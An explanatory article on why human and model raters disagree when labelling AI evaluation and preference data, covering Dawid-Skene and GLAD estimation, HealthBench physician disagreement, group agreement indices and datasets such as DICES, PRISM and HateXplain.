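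The record for the tenant who never said where she lives would hold the five original votes and the entry "cannot be settled: location missing". If someone later adds a city to the prompt, the same item can go to a tenancy lawyer, who can look up the deadline.

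## Estimating difficulty and rater skill with statistical models

Panels are expensive, so a team may want to learn more from the votes it already has. If the dataset records which rater gave which label, a statistical model can estimate how reliable each rater is and how difficult each item is, even when nobody knows the right answers.

### Weighing votes by skill

The best-known method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often individual doctors make mistakes about patients whose true condition is unknown. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, describe the original data, in which five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them rated every patient three times, several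 weeks apart.

The model gives every item one true label. Let πₖ be the share of items whose true label is k. Each rater j also has a table of error rates, θⱼ(k, l), which is the probability that she gives label l to an item whose true label is k. The table can show, for example, that a rater often passes wrong solutions but seldom fails correct ones. If raters err independently of each other, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each true label:

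P(true label is k) = πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yⱼ) / Σₘ πₘ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(m, yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the label that rater j gave.

Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time says that a solution is correct, and two raters who are right 60% of the time say that it is wrong. Before anyone votes, both answers are equally likely. If the solution is correct, the probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is wrong, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The model therefore gives a probability of 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80% that the solution is correct, even though two of the three raters said it was wrong. It would take six of the weaker raters to outweigh the strong one. If only 10% of the solutions in the dataset were correct, instead of half, the same three votes would give a probability of 31%.

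A plain vote count loses this information. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that a measure based on vote shares gives every item with the same split the same score. The paper instead uses Dawid and Skene's model to find language-model judgments that are likely to be wrong.

In practice, nobody knows the 90% and the 60% in advance. Dawid and Skene estimate them with a loop called expectation-maximisation, or EM:

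1. Start with a guess at each item's true label, such as the vote shares. An item with one yes and two noes starts at 33% yes.
2. Treat the guesses as the truth and calculate each rater's error rates from them. The item above counts as a third of a "yes" item and two thirds of a "no" item. Calculate the overall share of "yes" items in the same way.
3. Put these error rates into Bayes' rule to get a new probability for each item.
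4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This looks circular, but the pattern of agreement does contain information about skill. The 90% rater agrees with each of the 60% raters on 58% of items (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), while those two agree with each other on only 52%. If each rater is equally accurate on "yes" and "no" items, then the agreement rates a₁₂, a₁₃ and a₂₃ are enough to recover the first rater's accuracy p₁:

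(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1) = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64

So 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and p₁ is 0.9. Accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates, so the method has to assume that raters generally do better than chance. With only two raters, there is one agreement rate and two unknown accuracies, so the equation has no unique solution.

Dawid and Skene call EM "slow but sure". In this example, with many items, the first round gives estimated accuracies of 72%, 70% and 70% for the three raters. When the other two raters outvote the strong one, the model doesn't rate the strong rater's label as more probable until about the eleventh round.

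Small datasets cause a different problem. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the number of error rates grows with the square of the number of possible labels. The anaesthetists' four-point scale requires estimating 63 unknowns from 315 ratings. Pullin and colleagues report that with so little data, EM often estimates some error rates at exactly 0 or 1. An error rate of exactly 0 lets one rater's vote rule out a label that everyone else chose. Their software averages over many plausible error rates, which makes it less overconfident. It still graded 40 of the 45 patients with near certainty, but split one patient 60–40 between two neighbouring grades.

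### Raters who share a mistake

Multiplying the raters' probabilities together is valid only if they err independently. If ten raters who are each right 60% of the time all say yes, the model puts the probability of yes at 98%. But if all ten learned the same rule from the same web page, their votes give no more evidence than one vote, and the probability should be 60%.

Language models that act as judges are especially likely to err together, because they share training data and designs. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that a method that assumes judges err independently can keep making a constant share of errors however many judges vote, even when every judge is better than chance. In the same cases, a method that accounts for the dependence makes almost no errors. Accounting for dependence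 also improved results on three real datasets labelled by six judge models.

Shared mistakes also distort the estimates of skill. Suppose a dataset contains mostly items like the tenant's, on which three raters share a false belief and two former housing advisers know the law. The loop starts from the majority's answers, so it rates the three as accurate and the advisers as less accurate. The next round gives the advisers' votes less weight. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) notes that the estimated error rates can also help to determine what each crowdworker costs. If they were used that way here, the advisers could be paid less because of their correct answers.

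The model also gives each rater only one error table for the whole dataset, so it can't represent someone who is excellent on tenancy law and ordinary on everything else. Majority voting may be safer when the model's assumptions fail. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, describe majority voting as robust to a wrong model and Dawid and Skene's method as sensitive to one.

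A team can protect itself by including items whose answers it has verified and holding those answers fixed during estimation. A senior person's judgment isn't enough to verify an answer. Walter and Irwig warned clinical researchers that assuming a senior clinician is always right biases the estimated error rates of everyone else, because a junior who correctly disagrees gets marked wrong.

### Adding item difficulty

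In Dawid and Skene's model, a rater is just as likely to mislabel an obvious "yes" item as a borderline one. GLAD, which Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues proposed in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), gives each item its own difficulty. The name stands for "Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties". The probability that rater i labels item j correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢβⱼ))

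where αᵢ is the rater's skill and 1/βⱼ is the item's difficulty. Some invented values show how the two interact.

| | Easy item (β = 1) | Difficult item (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled rater (α = 3) | 95% | 57% |
| Ordinary rater (α = 1) | 73% | 52% |
| Rater who guesses (α = 0) | 50% | 50% |
| Rater who mixes up the labels (α = −3) | 5% | 43% |

GLAD uses the same kind of loop, but step 2 estimates skills and difficulties instead of error tables. It can use votes from a rater who has swapped the two labels, because a negative α makes each of her votes count as evidence for the other label.

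Whitehill and colleagues compared GLAD with Dawid and Skene's method and majority vote on 1,000 simulated images, half easy and half hard, with 50 simulated labellers. All the labellers got the easy images right. On the hard ones, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad labellers 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1, but that must be a slip, since a majority of labellers who are each 95% accurate would almost never be wrong. You would expect majority vote to mislabel about 11% of the images if the bad labellers outnumbered the good ones 25 to 1.

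Difficulty matters here because average accuracy understates how much more a good labeller's vote should count on hard images. Over all the images, a bad labeller is right 77% of the time and a good one 97.5%. On the log-odds scale, where independent votes add up, those averages make a good labeller's vote count as much as about three bad labellers' votes. On the hard images, it should count as much as about eighteen.

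The gain was smaller with real people. Twenty crowdworkers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment or were just social. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for the majority vote. Labeling every smile social would have matched the experts on 64%.

Whitehill and colleagues describe GLAD as a version of item response theory for cases without an answer key. Examiners use item response theory to analyse standardised tests, and its usual formula has two numbers for each question:

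P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the candidate's ability. The difficulty b is the ability at which a candidate has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and the discrimination a is how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) applies the method to language models. One of its items has a discrimination of about 2.45, so it is good at separating models of nearly equal ability.

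### Why hard and ambiguous items look alike

Whitehill and colleagues call an image of infinite difficulty "very ambiguous", one that even the best rater has only a 50% chance of labelling correctly. This merges two causes of disagreement. When the tenant doesn't say where she lives, the question about her deadline has no right answer. But every item in GLAD has a true label, so the model assigns one here too and fits the raters' disagreement with a low β. An item about an obscure statute that none of the raters has read also gets a low β.

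Dawid and Skene's model has no difficulty term to account for the split, so it can be even more misleading. If five raters who are each right 80% of the time split 3–2 on the tenant's item, the model gives an 80% probability that the majority chose the true answer.

To tell a hard item from an ambiguous one, we also need to know how the answers change with rater skill. On a two-choice item, a rater who knows nothing can still guess right half the time, so examiners often add a floor to the formula: P(correct) = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). The table uses this version for a hard item with a = 2 and b = 2. For the ambiguous item, it shows how often raters would match an answer key that had picked one of two equally good labels.

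| Rater's ability (θ) | Hard item | Ambiguous item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 50% |
| 1 | 56% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 50% |

If all the raters have abilities of 1 or less, the team would need more than 500 votes on a single item to distinguish 56% from 50% reliably. About ten specialists with an ability of 3 would be enough. The team has to measure the specialists' skill on other items with known answers, because a model that estimates both skill and truth from the same votes can fit those votes by changing either one.

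On some hard items, raters do worse than guessing. Most raters get the fourteen-day deadline wrong, for example, so their accuracy on it is below 50%. GLAD can't represent accuracy that low for a rater with positive skill, and will usually treat the popular answer as the true one. A group of specialists would expose the mistake, provided the team knows they are specialists.

Adding context can also distinguish ambiguous items from difficult ones, as it can when raters give ranges of acceptable scores. Supplying a missing fact settles an ambiguous item but doesn't help a specialist with a difficult one, which already contains everything they need.

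Repeat ratings and an option to abstain help with a different part of the problem. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove how little a forced choice between two answers reveals without them. They code a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1 and no preference as 0, and describe each item with three quantities:

- μ is the average response.
- τ is the variance between raters' own long-run averages, which measures lasting disagreement.
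- u (α in their notation) is the share of responses that express no preference.

If raters with no preference must choose and flip a fair coin to do so, the votes determine only μ. Any values of u and τ fit the votes as long as u ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − u − μ². With an even split (μ = 0), the raters could all be wavering (τ = 0, u = 0), they could form two firm camps (τ = 1, u = 0), or none of them could have a preference (τ = 0, u = 1). More votes of the same kind won't distinguish these cases.

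Repeat ratings reveal τ through the subtraction described earlier, because the rate at which raters disagree with each other exceeds the rate at which they disagree with themselves by exactly τ/2. Letting raters abstain reveals u. Saravanan and colleagues checked this only on simulated data, with 512 ordinary votes per item, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 votes with an option to abstain. A real project with a handful of votes per item can estimate these quantities for a large group of items, but not for individual items.

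The three quantities together still don't measure difficulty, because the theory doesn't include correct answers. Abstentions can still come from ignorance or ambiguity, and lasting disagreement can still come from false beliefs or differing values. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) has the same limitation. It defines an item's ambiguity as the probability that a rater calls it unsolvable or, if not, that a second rater who thinks it solvable gives a different answer. This definition treats raters as interchangeable, so it doesn't account for skill.

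The assumption of one true answer is easier to relax. One version of Chew and colleagues' measurement model allows each rater to have her own true label, and they propose a way to check whether shared or individual true labels fit a dataset better.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

When there are too few votes to diagnose individual items, a team can still use variance decomposition to estimate where the disagreement in the whole dataset comes from. This method divides the total variation in the labels into shares for the rater, the criterion or item, and whatever is left over.

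In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein name three parts of the variation between people who judge the same cases. Level noise comes from some people being stricter than others on average. Pattern noise comes from individual reactions to particular cases, such as a doctor who is lenient overall but harsh on any answer that recommends antibiotics. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgment of the same case at different times. If the three parts are independent, their variances add up:

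total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Removing unusually strict or lenient raters reduces level noise but does little to reduce pattern noise, which may come from special knowledge, a personal reading of the instructions or a difference in values.

### How physicians disagree in HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well language models answer health questions. Physicians read a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion, and mark whether the answer meets the criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, February 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases using 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

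| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

A variance of 0.0043 means that a physician's tendency to mark a criterion as met typically differs from the average by about 6.6 percentage points (the square root of 0.0043). Borgohain and Mariathas equate this share with level noise. Seven physicians stood out, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points.

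They equate the 81.8% with pattern and occasion noise, which overstates the noise. Their model has no term for the individual case, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between cases that the physicians agree about, such as one answer telling the user to call an ambulance and another not. The rate of disagreement gives a rough correction. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within cases is half the probability that two raters disagree, or about 0.11, which is about 60% of the total variance of 0.18. Pattern and occasion noise then make up nearly all of the disagreement. Level noise makes up only about 4%, so the conclusion that differences in graders' strictness matter little still holds.

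The criterion accounts for 15.8% of the variation in the labels but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. HealthBench's labels for the topic and type of case explained none of the remainder. The physicians' specialties made no clear difference either, though Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded. A model that used the meaning of the text to predict disagreement did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.485), and one that used features such as length reached 0.58. Raghu and colleagues reached 0.78 on retinal photographs, so using predicted disagreement to choose cases for a second read may work much less well for medical conversations.

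In a separate consensus process, physicians tagged some of the prompts by whether they involved uncertainty and whether more information could resolve it.

| Physicians' tag for the prompt | Cases | Split |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing information or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information or unclear wording raised the odds of a split among physicians by a factor of 2.55. Real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). A separate set of tags showed a similar pattern, with physicians splitting on 35.3% of cases whose prompts lacked enough context and 25.8% of those that had enough.

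Real uncertainty may have had no effect because the physicians were judging an answer, not diagnosing the patient. They can agree that the evidence on a treatment is mixed and that a good answer should admit it. The three groups' split rates average 19.2%, the same as the rate for the part of HealthBench about hedging, so the comparison probably covers only cases about how well an answer expresses uncertainty. When information is missing, a grader has to decide whether the model should have asked for it or could reasonably guess, and the criterion may not settle that.

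The tags may also contribute to the gap. They came from a consensus process, so a prompt may have no tag if physicians couldn't agree on whether the medicine was uncertain. If the graders applied different criteria to the three groups, that could also explain some of the gap. A more convincing test would be to add the missing facts to the same prompts and have physicians grade them again. Even if the whole effect is real, the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

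Two features of the data limit how well anyone can explain the graders' disagreements. First, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so nearly every split is 1–1. As with the imaginary datasets that shared a kappa of 0.60, a split rate of 22.5% could come from coin tosses on 45% of the cases or from random slips in 13% of each grader's labels. Second, no physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest occasion noise could be 20% to 40% of the remainder. They base this on how often pathologists in a study by Jackson and colleagues changed their own diagnoses of atypia, the least consistent category in that study, so the estimate is a weak guide to ordinary medical questions.

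### Lasting disagreement or too few votes

With so few votes, it can also be unclear whether people are really divided. If two of three raters prefer A, the standard error on that 67% is about 27 percentage points, and the next hundred raters might nearly all prefer A. If 60 of 100 raters prefer A, the standard error is about 5 points and the division is real. A 2026 workshop paper, *Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data*, presents a model meant to tell these two cases apart, so that a team can collect more votes in the first and keep the disagreement in the second.

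A common way to measure uncertainty is to train several models and compare their predictions, but this tends to mix the two kinds of uncertainty. The workshop model estimates the average preference and the spread of preferences in separate parts, and training adjusts each part through its own path. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a similar design because two kinds of uncertainty that come from the same predicted probability are mathematically tied, so a change in one changes the other.

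Such models still depend on data about disagreement, which is lost when a dataset keeps only the majority label. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), a related model's ambiguity scores had a correlation of 0.785 when it learned from labels that recorded disagreement, and 0.523 when it had no such labels.

The evidence for the workshop model is preliminary. On synthetic data with known answers, it ranked items by their need for more votes substantially better than the standard method. On a set of disputed items from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, its two scores were less closely correlated than the standard method's. That shows the scores differ, but not that they are meaningful, since random scores would also be uncorrelated. The check closest to real use was a simulation with held-out raters,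 in which the recommendations went in the predicted direction.

A wide spread can also come from missing information rather than a conflict of values. When the tenant doesn't say where she lives, for example, the rule could preserve a disagreement that knowing her city would have resolved.

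## Recognising and handling conflicts of values

More votes can show that raters' disagreement will last, but not that it is about values. In the last version of the tenant's case, three raters think the assistant should take her side and two think it owes the landlord some fairness. A team should check four things before it calls that a conflict of values.

1. The raters give the same answers when they see the item again. If they don't, they are wavering or never had a preference.
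2. They agree on the facts. Asked separately, all five say that the landlord has thirty days. If some of them believe in fourteen, the item is hard.
3. They agree on what the instructions ask for. If "better" means "more useful to the tenant" to three of them and "more even-handed" to the other two, the item is ambiguous.
4. The same people take the same sides on other items that raise the same question. The two who spoke up for the landlord also want fairness for an absent employer or a former husband. If the division appears on one item only, the cause probably lies in that item.

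Raters can pass checks on their reliability and still disagree with one another. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of the relevant dialect labelled each comment as sexist or not. When comments were repeated in a later batch, raters gave the same label as before 93.4% of the time, and they labelled 98.3% of the hidden test items correctly. Yet all three raters agreed on only 65.9% of the comments.

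When three people split on a yes-or-no question, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so any two raters disagreed on about 23% of the comments. Raters disagreed with their own earlier answers on 6.6% of repeated comments. Subtracting the second figure from the first, as in the section on repeat ratings, leaves about 16 percentage points, or roughly 70% of the disagreement, attributable to lasting differences between people. The estimate is rough because it relies on only 96 repeated comments.

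Those differences might reflect values. One Moroccan rater called 33% of the comments sexist and another called 55% sexist, which looks like a difference in thresholds. But the raters may also have understood the guidelines' definition of sexism differently in borderline cases. The test items can't rule this out because they were all clear cases, as Bazaid and Zubiaga acknowledge. The guidelines listed eight types of sexism, including "benevolent sexism", but raters recorded only a yes or a no. If they had also named the type, the team could have seen whether the raters disagreed about what a comment meant, what the definition covered, or neither.

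### Comparing agreement within and between groups

The fourth check needs a statistic. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, propose one that compares how well people agree inside a group with how well they agree with everyone else:

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and the others

The numerator can be Krippendorff's alpha, and the denominator can be a version of alpha that compares only raters from different groups. Both correct for chance agreement. An index of 1 means that knowing someone's group doesn't help predict whom they will agree with.

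In an invented example, ten raters each choose between answers A and B on 100 items. Beforehand, the team asks them whether an assistant should side with its user or also weigh the interests of people outside the conversation, and five choose each option. The two groups want the same answer on 70 items and opposite answers on the other 30. Each rater also mistakenly chooses the answer they don't want on a random 10% of items. Each group wants A on half the items, so chance agreement is 50%.

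Two raters from the same camp agree if both follow their camp's view or both slip, which happens on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items. Raters from different camps also agree on 82% of the 70 shared items, but on the other 30 they agree only if exactly one of them slips, which happens 18% of the time. Their overall agreement rate is therefore 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.18 ≈ 63%.

| | Groups based on the raters' stated views | Groups drawn at random |
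|---|---|---|
| Agreement within groups | 82% | about 71% |
| Agreement between groups | 63% | about 71% |
| Within groups, corrected for chance | 0.64 | about 0.43 |
| Between groups, corrected for chance | 0.26 | about 0.43 |
| Group association index | 2.5 | about 1 |

The labels are the same in both columns. An ordinary agreement statistic for all ten raters would be about 0.43 and would not show the division.

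Prabhakaran and colleagues test whether an index of 2.5 could be due to chance by shuffling the group names among the raters many times and counting how often the shuffled groups score at least as high. The test needs enough raters to be informative. Ten raters can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the true division would come up by chance less than 1% of the time. Six raters can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect division would come up by chance 10% of the time.

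The team also has to choose the groups without looking at the labels it is testing. A program that sorts raters by how they voted will always find groups that agree internally, even in random data. If the team sorts raters that way, it should check the groups on new items.

A high index would not prove that the camps differ in values. They might want the same things from an assistant and only read "helpful" differently. That could produce the same numbers in the table, and repeat ratings can't rule it out. Rewriting the instructions and collecting the labels again is a partial test. If defining the word closes the gap, the raters had only understood it differently, unless the definition required one camp to set its values aside. For example, "helpful means taking the user's side" would close the gap in either case, because the second camp would have to follow it whatever its values were.

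Another approach is to ask raters to predict each other's labels. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) studies raters' predictions of how members of a group they don't belong to would label an item. If each group can predict the other's labels and still gives different ones, misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation, because the raters know what the others see in the item and disagree with it. A failed prediction is harder to interpret, since the raters may have relied on stereotypes.

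### What demographic groups explain

Most studies group raters by age, gender, race or country because those are easy to record. In three public datasets, these groupings reveal little about an individual's labels.

| Dataset | Who rated what | What group membership explained |
|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 104 people in the United States each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations | Group association index between 0.87 and 1.14 for five racial and ethnic groups |
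| PRISM | 1,500 people from 75 countries scored answers from 21 models, mostly to prompts they wrote themselves | No overall figure, though the ranking of models changed between regions |
| PluriHarms | 100 people each scored the same 150 prompts for harm | Raters' traits explained about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% with combinations of traits |

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited raters in roughly balanced groups by age and race. The conversations came from people who were trying to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters answered 16 questions about each one, and a single "yes" made the whole conversation unsafe. (A companion set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each from people in India and the United States.)

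Some conversations sharply divided raters by race. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which a person proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Lynching might understandably weigh more heavily with Black Americans.

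But a rater's race only weakly predicts her label, even in this conversation, which the researchers picked to illustrate the difference. If we count "unsure" as "not unsafe", two Black raters chosen at random agree about 56% of the time, two White raters about 52%, and a Black and a White rater about 45%.

Over the whole dataset, Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant effect of age or gender alone. Among the racial groups, only Latine raters agreed with each other significantly more than with everyone else, with an index of 1.14. Combining race and gender gave clearer results. White men had an index of 1.26, partly because they strongly preferred "safe" to "unsafe". Asian women had an index of 0.54, so they agreed with outsiders more than with one another. This suggests they had no shared view that a few hired raters could represent.

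The index can be misleading when agreement is low everywhere. In a second dataset, about 4,300 people from eight world regions judged whether social media comments were offensive. The over-50s from China and neighbouring cultures had an index of 2.2, but their agreement was only 0.14 with one another and 0.06 with everyone else. The index is the ratio of these two figures, so when both are very small, a high index does not show that the group shares a view.

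The share of the variation in DICES that comes from demographics is harder to determine. Homan and colleagues fitted a model using only which person rated which conversation, and it explained 58.8% of the variation. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. That small increase may understate the effect of demographics, because the first model already gave each rater a personal tendency, which would include any effect of their background. The added factors explain 28% when counted without the individual raters and conversations, but that figure doesn't isolate demographics either, because it includes the phase of collection, which made the largest difference to the ratings and involved different conversations.

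*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner answer because every rater scored every prompt. It used prompts chosen to be borderline and recorded ten demographic facts and 21 psychological measures for each rater. People who had more experience of toxic behaviour online gave higher harm scores, while raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. Together the traits explained 2.3% of the variation in scores. Allowing them to interact, so that education could matter more for some personalities than for others, raised this to 6.9%. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%.

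Li and colleagues point out that traits could never have explained much of the total variation, because most of it comes from the prompts. But traits also explain little of the disagreement. If we set aside only the 27.3% of variation that prompt features explain, traits and their interactions account for about 9% of the rest. Prompts probably differ in ways those features miss, and setting those differences aside as well would raise that share somewhat. Some of the remaining variation is inconsistency, as discussed in the section on repeat ratings.

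The failure of the psychological measures is more surprising than that of age and gender, because they included questionnaires about life values and moral judgement. The researchers may have lost useful detail when they compressed all 21 measures into three broad factors, which they call weakly interpretable. But a general questionnaire about tradition and benevolence may also reveal little about whether a rater thinks a chatbot should list the objects people use to harm themselves. It is probably better to ask raters directly about the issue that seems to divide them, as in the invented example.

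Two other studies also suggest that raters' demographics do little to predict their labels. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), named after the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average, added demographic groups to models that predict each rater's toxicity labels and found no significant improvement. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation in labels of sexism in tweets to the tweets themselves, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else.

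PRISM contains the richest information about individuals but is the hardest to use for this purpose. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked participants to describe their values and how an AI should behave, then had them talk to several models and score the answers. They encouraged participants to raise controversial topics and didn't define a good answer. Some participants happened to ask the same thing. One cluster, on whether God exists, contained seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Across such clusters, people still preferred different answers.

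Most people wrote their own prompts, however, so differences between groups partly reflect what each group talked about. One model fell seven places in the ranking among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places in Africa. Rankings also shifted a good deal between random samples of 100 people, so some of these movements may be noise. It seems clear that no model pleased a majority. In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of giving the answer a person liked best of the four on the screen.

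Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is good evidence that people's general opinions are stable, but weaker evidence that their labels are. When the same people both scored and ranked four models in one sitting, the two methods gave the same favourite only 69% of the time.

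The researchers also trained one model on everyone's PRISM ratings and another that adjusted to each participant's own. Participants didn't know which was which. They chose the personalised model's first answer as the best in 31.8% of trials and the pooled model's in 28.5%, and after a longer conversation the difference in rankings was no longer significant. Both models did clearly better than the one they started from. Perhaps people mostly want the same things from a chatbot, or perhaps a few dozen ratings per person are too few to show how their preferences differ. The results fit either explanation, but they give little support to the idea that most splits in preference data come from deep differences between people.

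### The same words, different labels

A team can look at what the raters noticed instead of who they are. In the HateXplain dataset, three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 social media posts as hate speech, offensive or normal, and marked the words that led them to their label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) used these marks to study posts that some raters labelled hateful and others merely offensive.

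The overlap between two raters is the number of words both marked divided by the number that either marked. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58% had an overlap above one half, and some had marked exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who disagreed and 0.57 for pairs who agreed, a difference small enough to be chance. So raters who disagreed about the label had usually based it on the same part of the post.

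This makes it unlikely that many of the raters overlooked something. Their disagreement resembles that of the radiologists who all saw the same faint mark but disagreed about whether it was enough to count. Carelessness is still possible, because the key word in a hateful post is often an obvious slur, and a rater in a hurry can mark the slur and then click the wrong label. The disagreement also doesn't show that the raters have different values, since two people with identical values could draw the line between offensive and hateful in different places if nobody had told them where it was.

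Muhumuza and colleagues concede most of this, despite their title. They write that with three raters per post, they can't distinguish real differences in threshold from noise, and that a 2–1 split could come from one person misreading the post. They also have no information about the raters' backgrounds, so they can't tell a cultural difference from a personal quirk.

Their other evidence is weaker. In their test set, 42.6% of the split posts had votes only for "hate speech" and "offensive", which they treat as a sign that disagreement concentrates at a boundary of values. But three labels form only three pairs, so an even spread would put nearly a third of the splits there. They also found more disagreement about posts whose majority label was "offensive" (68%) than about hateful posts (51%) or normal ones (36%). The middle category of any scale has a neighbour on each side, so we would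 expect more disagreement there whatever the scale measured.

They do propose a useful test, which is to replace the two categories with a scale from 1 to 5. They predict that disagreement at the boundary would then fall. If it does, much of the original disagreement was about where to draw the line between the designers' two categories.

### Recording views or applying a rule

A team that has done the checks and is confident that an item is contested still needs to decide what the dataset is for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two approaches. Descriptive labelling encourages raters to give their own view, which produces a survey of what people believe. Prescriptive labelling discourages raters from doing this and asks them to apply a rule, so that a model trained on the labels will apply one belief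 consistently.

In the tenant's case, a descriptive team would ask which answer each rater prefers and record three votes for A and two for B. A prescriptive team would first write a rule, such as "take the user's side unless this requires saying something false", and then expect all five to choose A. The descriptive team would report low agreement as a finding, while the prescriptive team would conclude that the rule is unclear or that somebody hasn't followed it.

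Röttger and colleagues argue that the creators of a dataset should openly choose either a prescriptive or a descriptive approach, because datasets that mix the two serve neither purpose. DICES shows why this choice is difficult, since its crowd raters and in-house safety experts gave different verdicts on 34% of the conversations. The crowd was wrong about these if the dataset is prescriptive, but if it is descriptive, the expert label is the opinion of a small group who write safety guidelines. The experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe where the crowd's majority called them safe, and the reverse happened in 4%. This suggests that the experts applied a stricter threshold, rather than that either side made scattered mistakes, but it doesn't show which threshold is right.

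Descriptive labelling leaves open whose views should count when a model has to give one answer. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes that choice explicit. According to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), the system represents the text, the individual rater and the rater's demographic groups as lists of numbers, and combines them to predict that rater's label. The developer chooses a panel, and its members' predicted votes decide the outcome.

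The composition of the panel can decide the result. Suppose 90% of raters who favour the user would choose answer A, as would 20% of those who care about outsiders. If 70% of the original pool favours the user, A gets 69% of the vote. If the two groups have equal seats on the panel, A gets 55%, and if the second group has seven of ten seats, A gets 41% and loses. Whoever recruits raters for an ordinary majority vote also chooses the mix, but unintentionally.

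Jury learning leaves developers to decide which panel is fair, and it depends on how well the system can predict people's labels. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) observes that the studies reporting gains from demographic information, including the original work on jury learning, didn't compare their models with ones given only each rater's ID. Demographic groups may therefore add little to what the system learns from a person's past labels. If so, it makes more sense to assign jury seats by stated views than by race or age.

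Averages are also easier to predict than individuals. In the PRISM-X study, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant from a written profile. GPT-4o saw the participant's real conversations with four models and picked that person's favourite 40% of the time, against 25% by chance. Yet its overall ranking of the models correlated at 0.99 with the human ranking. Jury learning may do better, because GPT-4o is an old model and jury learning trains on each rater's labels instead of a profile. But a simulated panel could still be accurate in aggregate while misrepresenting the individual people it is meant to represent.

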